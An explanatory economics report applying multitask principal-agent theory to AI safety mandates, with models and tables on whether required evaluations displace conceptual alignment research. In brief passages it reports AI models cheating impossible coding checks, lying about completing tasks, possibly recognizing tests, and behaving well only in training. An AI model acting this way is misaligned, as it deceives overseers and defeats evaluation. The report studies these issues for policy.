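# The multitask incentive problem in AI safety mandates and the neglect of unmeasurable alignment work

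## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

The multitask incentive problem is a result in contract theory, the branch of economics that studies how one party can get another to do what it wants. When only some of a worker's duties can be measured, rewarding those duties may lead the worker to neglect the rest. The standard example is a schoolteacher. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1991) took it from a debate at the time over whether to tie teachers' pay to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking, and practice in speaking and writing so that they could teach the narrow skills that appear on standardized tests. The opponents argued that a fixed wage would be better than rewarding only the part of teaching that a test can measure. The paper's model gives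 conditions under which the opponents are right. The harder it is to measure one duty, the weaker the case for rewarding any other duty that competes with it for the teacher's time.

A similar problem may arise when governments regulate AI. A safety mandate is a legal duty on AI developers to carry out or disclose specified safety work. An official can check that a developer tested a model and reported the results, but not whether its researchers thought hard about why their alignment methods (the techniques meant to make an AI system do what people intend) might fail in a more capable model. If the law requires the tests but cannot require the thinking, a developer may shift effort from thinking to testing and understand its system less well, despite having more test results to report.

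This can happen without anyone cheating. Holmström and Milgrom do mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who cheated in 1989 by giving students answers to the state's basic skills tests to improve the teacher's own rating. But a teacher who honestly drills students for the test and drops everything else has falsified nothing, and an inspector would find the records accurate. The worry about safety mandates is mostly about honest behavior of this kind.

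### Principal, agent and what a regulator can verify

Economists call the party that wants work done the principal and the party that does it the agent. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) gives as examples a manager and an employee, a client and a lawyer, a patient and a doctor, and a company's board and its chief executive. Here the principal is the regulator, acting for the public, and the agent is the AI developer together with its staff. Treating the company and its staff as one agent is a simplification, but for most purposes a harmless one. The law binds the company, and its managers then decide what its researchers work on, so the managers and researchers are themselves a second principal and agent.

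The relationship is difficult because the agent's preferences differ from the principal's and the principal cannot measure the agent's performance perfectly. This produces moral hazard, which *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) defines as the incentive problem that arises when an action is costly to the agent and others observe it imperfectly. Adverse selection is a different problem, in which the agent hides a fact about itself before the relationship begins, as when a regulator cannot tell careful companies from careless ones. The problem here is moral hazard, because the regulator cannot tell how much care a given company took over its latest model. The hidden action is usually called "effort", though Holmström warns against taking the word literally. For an AI developer, it would include senior researchers' attention and the computing time they get to use.

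If the principal could confirm what the agent did, it could solve most of the problem by promising a fixed payment for the right action and withholding it otherwise. Contract theorists separate two senses of "confirm". An action is observable if the other party can see it, and verifiable if that party could also prove it to whoever enforces the agreement, such as a court. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) includes both failures among the reasons why contracts leave things out. Nobody can observe some actions, and an enforcer cannot verify others at reasonable cost even though people can observe them. The second case matters in research, where the head of a safety team often knows which colleagues have thought a problem through but would struggle to prove it to a judge.

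Holmström illustrates the problem with BP. Before the oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, the company had encouraged its exploration arm to be more aggressive, and successful exploration is easy to measure. Inspectors can monitor safety to some extent, but they cannot easily monitor how strictly people follow the rules from day to day. A slight delay in repairing a backup system seems to pose minimal risk, so people under pressure accept it. Holmström offers this only as one likely cause among several. The conflict at BP was easy to identify because the measured task was production and the neglected one was safety, whereas a mandate on AI developers rewards one kind of safety work, possibly at the expense of another.

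In this report, the agent is always the developer and its staff. Some of the AI literature applies the same economics to the AI system instead. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat the system as the agent and its reward function as the incomplete contract. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove within a formal model that an optimized AI system will put too little effort into the aspects of quality that its evaluation does not cover.

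### An evaluation and a piece of conceptual research

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do, which a developer or outside tester runs to inform a safety decision. One such test gives a model programming tasks that are impossible to complete and counts how often it tries to cheat the accompanying checks. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a result of this sort in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 attempted to cheat 45% of the time by default, and a related one in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having completed an impossible task in 29% of samples. Newer models have since replaced both, but each result is a number from a procedure that someone else could repeat. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) notes that many AI companies and outside organizations already run evaluations for misaligned behaviour,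 including sabotage and covert scheming.

If the next model scores zero instead of 45%, it may have become honest, or it may have become better at recognizing a test. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that researchers cannot measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced system directly, because nobody can safely put it in a position to do serious harm and wait to see whether it does. Researchers instead measure stand-ins, such as the rate of cheating on coding tasks, and then judge how well these indicate alignment. There are no clear criteria for grading that judgement, and Bowkis and colleagues argue that people make systematic errors in such judgements.

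Conceptual alignment research is work on what alignment requires and why a method should or should not hold up in more capable models. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how other people can assess it. In most sciences, researchers can eventually check a claim with an experiment or a proof. In conceptual research, the assessor has only thinking and arguing to go on when the assessment is due. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough in the everyday sense, but it falls outside this definition because physicists could check its mathematics and test its predictions.

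One of Carlsmith's examples is an analysis of "learned optimization" that Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in 2019. They argued that selecting a model for good behaviour during training might produce one that pursues a goal of its own, and that this goal might match the intended one only in the situations that training covered. Such a model could even behave well because it understood that it was in training, and stop afterwards. In 2019 there was no AI system on which to test this argument. An inspector could have confirmed that the paper existed, but not that its reasoning was sound or that it had taken a year of thought instead of a week. Carlsmith adds that more capable models have since allowed researchers to test some of these ideas, though this came too late to help anyone who had to assess the work when it was new.

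Documentable work is safety work that leaves a record an outsider can check, such as an evaluation report or a published safety framework. Unmeasurable work is safety work whose amount or quality an outsider cannot verify at the time. Conceptual research is the clearest example, but plenty of alignment research is experimental and leaves good records. Evaluations also include unmeasurable work, since someone must decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment and how to read an ambiguous transcript.

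Alignment researchers disagree about how much would be lost if the unmeasurable part of their work shrank. Carlsmith reports that some consider conceptual research the only kind that matters and others consider it basically irrelevant. Carlsmith thinks that building a safe superintelligence will need a good deal of it, but that building AI systems that can take over alignment research may need no major conceptual advance. Someone who thinks conceptual research is irrelevant has little reason to fear its displacement. Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to worry anyway. In most fields later work exposes earlier mistakes, but an overly optimistic judgement about alignment could lead a developer to release a dangerous system before anyone found the error.

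### Why anyone wants a mandate

The case for safety mandates begins with competition between developers. Safety work takes money and time, so a developer that skips it can charge less or move faster than one that does it.

Suppose two developers each expect to earn 100 from a new model, and testing it properly costs 10. If only one tests, the other gets to market sooner and takes 15 of the tester's revenue. Both also care about safety, and each puts a value of 8 on every developer that tests, itself included. If both test, each ends up with 100 − 10 + 16 = 106. If neither does, each has 100, so both would prefer that everyone test. But each developer does better by skipping the tests, whatever its rival does. If the rival tests, skipping yields 100 + 15 + 8 = 123, against 106 for testing. If the rival skips, skipping yields 100, against 100 − 10 − 15 + 8 = 83 for testing. Both therefore skip,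 and each ends up with 6 less than it would have had under a rule requiring both to test.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this as a collective-action problem, in which expectations about competitors lead developers to deploy earlier and evaluate less than they would like. It adds that competition does not always reduce safety, because legal liability and customers' demand for reliable systems can increase it. In the example, if customers preferred tested models strongly enough, the 15 would go to the developer that tests, and the problem would disappear. Many specialists probably expect competition to reduce safety. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' judgements, one participant expected market forces to push firms to release models even when the firms knew internally that outsized harms were likely. Another suggested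 that developers jointly own an insurance company, use it to police one another and set minimum standards for the industry. Common minimum standards therefore need not come from a legislature, though a legislature can bind a developer that would rather not join.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and summaries of their risk assessments. According to the California State Senate press release, the bill turns the companies' voluntary commitments into law to create a level playing field. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, endorsed the bill on the same ground and warned that without it developers could face growing incentives to "dial back" their safety and disclosure programs to compete. Anthropic stands to benefit from a rule that holds its rivals to practices it says it already followed, but it may still be right about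 the incentives.

Another, simpler reason for a mandate is that governments lack information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test their systems and monitor emerging risks. A duty to disclose would help with this even if competition had no effect on safety.

A minimum standard does not necessarily raise safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer and a specialist firm that adapts its technology, and finds that a weak safety requirement on the specialist alone can leave the final product less safe. The harm in that model comes from how the two firms divide the investment between them, whereas the multitask problem can arise inside a single firm. The rule in the example above works because an inspector can tell whether the two developers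 tested. If the example involved conceptual research instead of testing, the payoffs would be the same, but no inspector could enforce the rule. A mandate therefore removes the competitive advantage of skipping evaluations, but not the advantage of skipping work that inspectors cannot check.

### Three questions for the evidence

Whether mandates crowd out unmeasurable alignment work in practice depends on facts that theory cannot supply.

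Economists call two tasks substitutes if doing more of one makes the other harder to do, and complements if it makes the other easier. Evaluations and conceptual research are substitutes if the same few people must do both in limited time. They could also be complements, because a surprising test result gives a theorist something to explain. The conclusions of Holmström and Milgrom's model depend on this distinction. For example, the case for rewarding test scores is stronger if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking.

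A mandate can displace unmeasurable research only if the company was already doing some. Holmström and Milgrom assume that teachers will teach some higher-order thinking without extra pay, because people enjoy work up to a point. The test-score bonus does harm by drawing them away from that teaching. The equivalent for an AI developer would be conceptual research that it already supports out of conviction or curiosity, or for the sake of its reputation.

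The incentive to neglect unmeasurable work grows with the reward for measurable work. A teacher whose whole salary depends on test scores has far more reason to abandon everything else than one who could earn only a small bonus. For a developer, the reward is mostly avoiding a penalty, and the strength of that incentive depends on the size of the penalty and on how much the law requires beyond what the company was already doing.

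## The multitask model step by step

Holmström and Milgrom wanted to explain why so many jobs pay a fixed wage even when the employer can measure output well and workers respond strongly to bonuses. In the older, single-task theory, the only reason to hold back a bonus is risk. Luck affects measured output, so a bonus makes a worker's income uncertain, and the employer has to pay extra to compensate. If luck played no part, the employer should pay the worker the full value of each additional unit of output. Adding a second task that nobody can measure gives another reason for a fixed wage, which applies even when the first task is measured perfectly.

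### Two efforts and one signal

The agent puts effort t1 into the measured task and effort t2 into the unmeasured task. For the schoolteacher, t1 is drilling basic skills and t2 is teaching pupils to think. For an AI developer, t1 could be running and writing up evaluations, and t2 could be conceptual research on alignment. In this model the principal pays for measured work, whereas a safety mandate requires a minimum amount of it.

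The two efforts, t1 and t2, produce a benefit B for the principal and impose a private cost C on the agent. The principal observes neither effort. It sees a signal x = t1 + ε, where ε is a random error with mean zero and variance σ², and has no signal of t2. Pay is a fixed salary plus a reward a1 for each unit of the signal. Under a fixed wage, a1 = 0. Economists call a high a1 a high-powered incentive.

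The random error makes the agent's pay uncertain. If r measures how much the agent dislikes risk, this uncertainty is as bad for the agent as losing ½·r·σ²·a1² in money. The loss grows with the square of the reward. With r·σ² = 1, it is 0.02 at a reward of 0.2 and 0.5 at a reward of 1.

Salary and bonus move money from the principal to the agent without changing the total. What the two parties have between them, the surplus, is therefore

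B − C − ½·r·σ²·a1².

The best reward maximizes this surplus, given that the agent chooses its efforts after learning the reward. The salary then divides the surplus between the principal and the agent. When the principal is a regulator, the surplus counts the developer's costs as well as the public's benefit, so a rule can reduce it by making the developer do a lot of work for little public benefit.

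### Deriving the best reward

Subscripts on B and C stand for rates of change. B1 is the benefit of one more unit of t1, and C1 is that unit's cost to the agent. C11 is how fast C1 rises as t1 grows, and C22 is the equivalent for t2. C12 is how much one more unit of t1 raises the cost of the next unit of t2. The tasks are substitutes if C12 is positive and complements if it is negative.

The agent works on the measured task until the next unit of effort would cost as much as it pays, so C1 = a1. It works on the unmeasured task until the next unit would cost it anything, so C2 = 0.

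When the reward rises a little, the agent does more of the measured task, and each extra unit raises the marginal cost of the unmeasured task by C12. To bring that marginal cost back to zero, the agent cuts t2 by C12/C22 for each extra unit of measured work. This ratio is the displacement rate. Because the agent spends less effort on t2, t1 rises by 1/(C11 − C12²/C22) for each unit of added reward.

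An extra unit of t1 therefore brings the principal B1 directly and loses it B2·C12/C22 through the work that the agent drops. It costs the agent a1. The dropped work saves the agent nothing at the margin, because it was already working on t2 up to the point where more would cost nothing. The principal should keep raising the reward until the net gain only just covers the added risk:

(B1 − B2·C12/C22 − a1) / (C11 − C12²/C22) = r·σ²·a1.

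Solving for a1 gives Holmström and Milgrom's formula:

a1 = (B1 − B2·C12/C22) / [1 + r·σ²·(C11 − C12²/C22)].

The numerator is the value of a unit of measured work minus the value of the unmeasured work it displaces. The denominator reduces the reward to allow for risk. It is larger when the agent is more risk-averse, when the signal is noisier, and when the agent responds less to rewards, because imposing risk on the agent then produces little extra effort. If the signal is exact or the agent does not mind risk, the denominator is 1 and the reward equals the numerator. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, suggests that risk aversion might matter less for firms than for individuals, so the numerator probably matters more for a large AI developer.

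The numerator is negative when a unit of measured work is worth less than the unmeasured work it displaces. The principal would then like to penalise measured performance, even though that performance is valuable in itself. But a penalty will often be useless, because an agent that can lower its score without effort will do so to escape it. The best available reward is then zero, even if the measure is perfectly accurate.

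The formula depends directly on how the tasks interact in the agent's cost, but not on how they interact in the principal's benefit. Suppose evaluation results make conceptual research more useful to the public but no easier to do. Running more evaluations will not lead the agent to do more of that research, so the added usefulness does not justify a higher reward for evaluations. If the results instead save a theorist time or suggest what to work on, they lower the cost of the research, and a higher reward for evaluations is justified as an indirect way to encourage it. People who call evaluations and theory complementary may mean either kind of link.

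### An example without noise

Let the benefit be t1 + 2·t2, so a unit of unmeasured work is worth twice as much as a unit of measured work. Let the agent's cost be

½(t1² + t2²) + 0.4·t1·t2 − 0.5·t1 − t2.

The squared terms make each task more tiring the more of it the agent does. The term 0.4·t1·t2 makes the tasks substitutes. The last two terms are negative because the agent likes doing some of each task, and it likes the unmeasured one more. With no noise, the formula for the best reward reduces to 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2, or a fifth of what measured work is worth to the principal.

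| Reward a1 | Measured effort t1 | Unmeasured effort t2 | Benefit | Cost to the agent | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | 0.95 | 2.02 | −0.51 | 2.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.86 | 2.07 | −0.48 | 2.55 |
| 1 | 1.31 | 0.48 | 2.26 | 0.09 | 2.17 |

A negative cost means that the agent enjoys the work on balance. With no reward, the agent already does a good deal of the unmeasured task. The best reward triples the measured effort and slightly reduces the unmeasured effort, for a gain of only about 0.02. Any reward above 0.4 leaves the two parties with less between them than a fixed wage would, and this includes paying the full value of measured work, as the single-task theory recommends. The full reward raises measured effort elevenfold, so someone who watched only the measured task would think it a great success.

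In the last row, the principal's benefit is still higher than under a fixed wage, at 2.26 instead of 2.02. The surplus falls because the agent's cost rises by 0.60 to produce that gain of 0.24, so the strong reward is wasteful with these numbers. If unmeasured work were worth 3 per unit instead of 2, the benefit itself would fall, from 2.98 under a fixed wage to 2.74 at a reward of 1, and the formula would give a best reward of −0.2. How bad displacement is therefore depends on how much the unmeasured work is worth, and specialists disagree about that for conceptual alignment research.

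If the principal could verify both efforts and ask for the best combination, it would choose 0.36 of the measured task and 2.86 of the unmeasured one, for a surplus of 4.55. The reward of 0.2 already produces the right amount of measured work. Nearly all the loss comes from having no way to pay for the unmeasured work. No choice of a1 can reduce that loss much, but setting the reward too high can noticeably increase it.

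If 0.4 becomes −0.4, doing more of one task makes the other easier. The best reward is then 1 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.8, well above the value of the measured work. Compared with no reward, it raises measured effort from 1.07 to 3.21, unmeasured effort from 1.43 to 2.29, and the surplus from 4.91 to 6.84. The principal overpays for measured work because that is the only way it can pay for unmeasured work. If the tasks do not affect each other, the best reward is 1.

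Noise lowers these rewards without changing the pattern. With r·σ² = 1, the best reward falls from 0.2 to 0.11 when the tasks are substitutes, and from 1.8 to 0.98 when they are complements.

### The home contractor and the case for a fixed wage

In the example a small reward did some good, but Holmström and Milgrom also prove a stronger result, their Proposition 1, in which the best reward is exactly zero. They introduce it with the case of home remodelling, where delays are common and can be very disruptive, yet surprisingly few contracts include a bonus for finishing on time. Contracts for commercial buildings often do. They attribute the difference to commercial construction being more standardised, which lets the buyer specify and check its quality. A homeowner cannot write courtesy, attention to detail or good advice into a contract, and a contractor chasing a bonus for speed would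 neglect them. They acknowledge another plausible explanation, that homeowners often change the design partway through and any deadline would then lapse.

The proof needs two assumptions beyond the general model. First, the contractor cares only about total hours, not how they are divided between tasks, and is content to work up to some number of hours without extra pay. Second, the job is worth nothing if the contractor spends no time on the unmeasured task.

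Suppose the contractor is happy to work 40 hours, and the job is worth $500 times the square root of t1·t2, where t1 is hours spent on speed and t2 is hours spent on care. Under a fixed wage, the contractor doesn't mind how the 40 hours are divided and will do as the homeowner asks. The homeowner asks for 20 hours of each, and the job is worth $10,000. Now add a bonus of $1 for each hour spent on speed. Every hour spent on care now costs the contractor $1, so the contractor spends none on care, and the job is worth nothing. A larger bonus only makes the contractor spend more hours on speed. A penalty on speed makes the contractor spend all 40 hours on care. The homeowner could have requested that division under a fixed wage, so the penalty cannot improve on the fixed wage.

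The fixed wage is best even if the contractor is risk neutral, meaning indifferent between a gamble and its average payoff, and no matter how accurately the homeowner can measure speed. In a talk reported by MIT Sloan, Holmström advised against giving incentives for competing tasks and suggested considering low incentives or none when a task is hard to measure.

The result is extreme because the model's assumptions are extreme. A contractor who takes some pride in careful work would not abandon it for a dollar an hour. The agent in the numerical example has a separate preference for the unmeasured task, so it gives that task up gradually, and a small reward on the other task does more good than harm. Researchers at an AI company are probably more like that agent than like the contractor. Many of them strongly prefer particular kinds of work, and an hour of a theorist's time is not interchangeable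 with an hour of a test engineer's. Holmström and Milgrom list freely movable effort among their simplifying assumptions because it rules out complementary tasks.

### What the agent does without being paid for it

Both results depend on the agent doing some unmeasured work without being paid for it. Single-task models usually assume that an agent with no incentive does no work. Holmström and Milgrom explain that this assumption is harmless in those models because the amount of unpaid work does not affect the best contract. With several tasks, that amount can matter a great deal.

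Much depends on the agent liking the tasks. If we remove the last two terms from the cost in the example, the agent no longer likes either task, and under a fixed wage it does nothing. At any positive reward it works only on the measured task, and no reward can make it work on the other. The best reward is 1, the full value of measured work, as in the single-task theory. The formula no longer applies because it assumes that the agent does some of both tasks.

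The best reward switches abruptly between these cases. With the agent's liking for the measured task back at its original value, the best reward is 0.2 whenever the agent's liking for the unmeasured task, which was 1 in the example, is above about 0.43. Below that point the best reward jumps to 1, because so little unmeasured work is left to protect that the principal does better to give it up and pay fully for the measured work. In this example, a regulator should therefore choose the same gentle incentive whether it thinks a company does a moderate amount or a great deal of conceptual research of its own accord, but a strong incentive if it thinks the company does almost none.

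Hiring agents who care about poorly measured work may also make stronger rewards safe. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) models a manager who divides a fixed resource between profit, which the firm measures well, and broader impact, which it measures badly. The firm wants to pay for profit so that the manager will act on private knowledge about where the resource is most productive, but this bonus draws too much of the resource away from impact. In the model, the firm can do better by hiring a manager who values impact more than the firm does, because this bias offsets the effect of the bonus and lets the firm make the bonus larger. If the bias is too strong, however, the manager spends too much on impact.

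The numerical example does not show this effect because every unit of unmeasured work in it is worth 2, however much the agent has already done. If each additional unit is worth less than the last, an agent who already does plenty of this work has a lower B2, so the formula subtracts less for displacement and the best reward is higher. In that case, a company full of researchers who would rather do theory could bear a fairly demanding evaluation duty. Chaigneau and colleagues contrast their result with a 2016 model by Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole, in which agents differ in motivation and choose among contracts. In that model, more motivated agents prefer weaker rewards on the measured task because strong rewards draw them away from work they care about. The two models are compatible because Bénabou and Tirole ask which contract a motivated person would pick when the employer cannot see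 who is motivated. Their result suggests that heavy measurement has another drawback for AI developers, since the researchers most committed to unmeasured work may prefer to work elsewhere.

### Measures that point away from the goal

So far the measure has captured one task and missed the other. Related work in accounting and economics, beginning with a 1994 paper by Gerald Feltham and Jim Xie, treats measures more generally. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes any performance measure by two properties, distortion and risk. Risk is the noise discussed above. Distortion is the gap between what raises the measure and what benefits the principal. It causes problems even when there is no noise and the agent does not mind risk.

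Gibbons gives a simple version. The agent's true contribution is f1·t1 + f2·t2, which no court can verify. The measure is g1·t1 + g2·t2, and the agent earns b for each unit of it. Each task costs half the square of the effort, and the tasks do not compete with each other. The agent then chooses t1 = b·g1 and t2 = b·g2. If we draw the pair (t1, t2) as an arrow, that arrow always points in the same direction as (g1, g2). Changing b makes it longer or shorter but cannot turn it towards the goal, (f1, f2). The best reward is

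b = (f1·g1 + f2·g2) / (g1² + g2²) = (|f|/|g|)·cos θ,

where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the two arrows and θ is the angle between them. The ratio of lengths is a correction for units: if the measure responds ten times as strongly to the same work, each point should earn a tenth as much. The cosine is 1 when the measure and the goal point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, in which case paying for the measure achieves nothing.

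*Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) shows that when the agent is risk neutral, the best reward can achieve a share of the ideal surplus equal to the square of this cosine. The following table applies this to a goal of (1, 2), the benefit in the earlier example, where the ideal surplus is 2.5.

| Measure (g1, g2) | Best reward b | Efforts (t1, t2) | Surplus | Share of ideal |
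|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | 1 | (1, 2) | 2.5 | 100% |
| (1, 1) | 1.5 | (1.5, 1.5) | 2.25 | 90% |
| (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 20% |
| (2, −1) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0% |

The third measure does not change when the agent works on the second task, as in the teacher example. The last measure falls. A count of evaluations completed per month might behave this way if staff who stopped to think about what a test meant completed fewer of them.

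A measure can also respond to worthless work. Suppose only careful testing has value, so the goal is (1, 0), but an official's impression of a safety report improves equally with careful testing and polished presentation, so the measure is (1, 1). The best reward is then ½. The agent puts equal effort into testing and polish, and half of the ideal surplus is lost. This harm differs from displacement because the agent spends some effort on making the report look good without abandoning any valuable work.

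Gibbons credits Baker with showing that a measure should be judged by the value of the actions it encourages, not by how closely it tracks the goal. A division's accounting earnings and the firm's share price may rise and fall together because the business cycle moves both. The correlation would be high even if managers could raise earnings by neglecting the firm's future. Similarly, even if careful companies happened to score well on a safety test, a company trying to raise its score might not become more careful.

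In Gibbons's version the tasks do not interact, so a measure that misses the second task leaves it undone but does not crowd it out. Budde extends the calculation to tasks that do interact and argues that the direction of the efforts a measure produces matters, not the direction of the measure itself. This connects the two theories. In the earlier example, if the tasks are independent, the best reward based on a measure that covers only the first task achieves 20% of the gain over a fixed wage that full verification of both tasks would achieve. The share falls to about 1% if the tasks are substitutes and rises to 49% if they are complements. The same incomplete measure can thus be nearly useless or quite good, depending on whether effort on one task makes the other harder or easier.

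One response is to add more measures. *Performance Measure Congruity and the Balanced Scorecard* (Budde, 2007) studies firms that score managers on several financial and other indicators. If the indicators together cover everything that matters to the firm, and a court could verify all of them, the firm can weight them so that a risk-neutral manager does exactly what it wants. A formal contract cannot achieve this if even one indispensable indicator is unverifiable. A regulator who adds a tenth documented evaluation may therefore know more about the testing but still have no measure that responds to conceptual research.

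### What the linear model leaves out

The model assumes that the principal knows B and C, so it knows what it would like the agent to do even though it cannot see what the agent does. Chaigneau and colleagues point out that multitask models typically make this assumption. They drop it in their own model, where only the manager knows which use of the resource is most productive. AI regulators are closer to this second situation. They would need to know how much another month of conceptual research was worth compared with another round of testing, and nobody can tell them with any confidence. This makes a detailed instruction riskier, because the developer may have to follow it despite knowing that it is a poor use of time.

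The model also covers only one period, so the agent chooses its efforts once, with no reputation to build and no future to consider. *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives* (Kaarbøe and Olsen, 2006) adds later periods, in which agents may work hard now to impress future employers, or hold back because good results today will raise tomorrow's target (the ratchet effect). With these incentives included, more distortion can increase the best monetary reward instead of lowering it. A developer faces a similar ratchet effect if it expects regulators to turn this year's voluntary tests into next year's requirements.

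Besides using pay, an employer can direct agents by dividing tasks among different people or restricting what they do on the side. Holmström (2018) concludes in lecture slides that the multitask problem arises whichever instrument the principal uses.

The assumption that pay rises in a straight line with performance is a further simplification. According to Gibbons, James Mirrlees showed in 1974 that some other contracts are better than the best linear one. A contract with a single step, which pays a high wage above some level of output and a very low one below it, can come close to giving the agent both full incentives and full insurance. Holmström and Milgrom had defended linear pay in an earlier paper, from 1987, by assuming that the agent acts repeatedly and sees its results as it goes. Under a step contract, such an agent stops trying once it passes the step. Managers may also shift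 results between periods to reach the step. At the food company Heinz, division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose from the year before, and they produced steady growth by changing when they shipped goods and by paying early for services they had not yet received.

*Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels, 2018) gives another reason for linear pay. An agent who can gamble with output at no cost will do so wherever a bend in the contract makes gambling profitable. If the agent is risk neutral and the principal cannot impose large losses on it, a linear contract is the most profitable way for the principal to prevent this. These arguments make linear pay a sensible starting point for analysing bonuses. They are less useful for analysing a legal minimum, which is a step, because a developer faces a penalty for falling short and earns nothing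 more for exceeding it.

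## What changes when the reward is a legal minimum

We can work out a developer's response to a legal minimum from Holmström and Milgrom's cost and benefit functions, although they do not analyse this case.

### The displacement test

Suppose the law requires at least F units of measured work, t1, and an inspector can see exactly how much the developer has done. If the developer would have done at least F anyway, nothing changes. If F is more than it would have done, and the penalty exceeds the cost of complying, the developer does exactly F, because doing more would add to its costs without earning anything. It chooses its unmeasured work, t2, as it did before, stopping when another unit would start to add to its costs, so C2(F, t2) = 0.

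Now raise the floor slightly. For each extra required unit, the developer cuts t2 by C12/C22, the same displacement rate as with a bonus, since the cost of unmeasured work depends on how much measured work the developer does and not on why it does it. For each unit added to the floor, the total safety benefit changes by

B1 − B2·C12/C22.

The benefit therefore falls only if

(C12/C22) × (B2/B1) > 1.

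A legal minimum does harm only if the displacement rate times the relative value of unmeasured work exceeds 1. For example, if each required unit of evaluation displaces a quarter of a unit of conceptual research, a unit of that research must be worth more than four units of evaluation for the minimum to do harm.

This test follows from Holmström and Milgrom's model, but they did not publish it as a theorem. It is closely related to their formula for the best reward because the change in benefit is that formula's numerator. A slightly higher floor reduces safety in exactly the cases where the best reward would be a penalty on measured work.

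Nobody knows either of the two numbers precisely for AI developers. Specialists disagree so much about the value of conceptual research that two of them could accept the same displacement rate and still reach opposite conclusions about a legal minimum.

### The example with a floor

In the earlier numerical example, the displacement rate is 0.4 and unmeasured work is worth twice as much as measured work. The product is 0.8, so a floor raises the benefit, but only by 0.2 for each required unit. If unmeasured work is worth three times as much, the product is 1.2 and each required unit lowers the benefit by 0.2. The table gives the benefit for both values, and the surplus in the last column uses the lower one.

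| Floor on t1 | Unmeasured effort t2 | Benefit if t2 is worth 2 | Benefit if t2 is worth 3 | Cost to the developer | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (t1 = 0.12) | 0.95 | 2.02 | 2.98 | −0.51 | 2.53 |
| 0.36 | 0.86 | 2.07 | 2.93 | −0.48 | 2.55 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 2.20 | 2.80 | −0.18 | 2.38 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 2.40 | 2.60 | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0 |

With a floor of 1, the developer does eight times as much measured work as before and about a third less unmeasured work. The public is safer if unmeasured work is worth 2, but not if it is worth 3, and an inspector would see the same compliance record in both cases.

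As with a steep bonus, the benefit and the surplus can move in opposite directions. If unmeasured work is worth 2, a floor of 1 raises the benefit by 0.18 but raises the developer's cost by 0.33, so the surplus falls. The surplus is highest at a floor of 0.36, and any floor above about 0.6 leaves it lower than no floor at all. A regulator who cares only about safety would ignore this and keep raising the floor. That is defensible if the harm is a catastrophe far larger than the developer's costs, but then the value of unmeasured work matters even more. A mandate can be burdensome without making AI less safe, so these are separate objections.

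The last row shows that displacement has a limit. Once the floor reaches 2.5, the developer has no unmeasured work left to cut, so each further unit of required work adds its full value. If unmeasured work is worth 3, the benefit falls until that point and then rises, passing its original level at a floor of about 2.98. By then, the developer's costs offset the entire benefit.

### How a floor differs from a bonus

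If the regulator can measure t1 exactly, a floor of 1 produces the same efforts as a bonus of 0.74 per unit. Holmström and Milgrom note in a footnote that a principal can use linear pay to set a perfectly measured activity at any level it likes. But the principal has to know the agent's costs to find the right bonus, while a regulator who sets a floor knows how much measured work it will get without knowing the developer's costs.

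A floor also gives the developer no reward for exceeding it. A bonus of 1, the full value of measured work, raises measured effort to 1.31 and lowers unmeasured effort to 0.48, whereas a floor of 1 leaves unmeasured effort at 0.60. The difference is larger in the home contractor example, where a bonus of $1 an hour for speed led the contractor to abandon care altogether and made a $10,000 job worthless. If the homeowner instead requires 25 of the 40 hours to go on speed, the contractor gains nothing by spending the other 15 on speed and will spend them on care if asked. The job is then worth about $9,680, about $320 less than with the better split of 20 hours each.

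If the inspector measures accurately, any penalty above 0.33 secures compliance with a floor of 1, because complying leaves the developer 0.33 worse off. Raising the penalty further has no effect. Suppose instead that the inspector's reading can be off by up to 0.2 in either direction, with every error in that range equally likely. If the penalty is above about 0.5, the developer will aim for 1.2 to be sure of passing, and its unmeasured work falls to 0.52. A vague legal standard with a heavy penalty might have the same effect, because a company that cannot tell how much documentation is enough will produce too much.

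### When displacement is large, small or negative

The displacement rate depends on where the developer finds the time for the extra measured work.

If total attention is fixed, each hour added to measured work takes an hour from unmeasured work, so the rate is 1. Holmström and Milgrom call such tasks perfect substitutes, and the home contractor's tasks were an example. If one of ten senior researchers works on evaluations and nine work on theory, a law requiring three on evaluations moves two away from theory. Safety then falls if a year of theory contributes more to it than a year of evaluations.

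If the safety budget can grow, the loss may be small. A company that hires test engineers to meet the requirement does not have to take anyone off conceptual research, although the hiring will take managers' time and the engineers will need computing power. If the cross term in the example were 0.05 instead of 0.4, unmeasured work would have to be worth twenty times as much as measured work before a floor did harm. The cross term is probably higher just after a law takes effect than a few years later, because experienced researchers are hard to find quickly.

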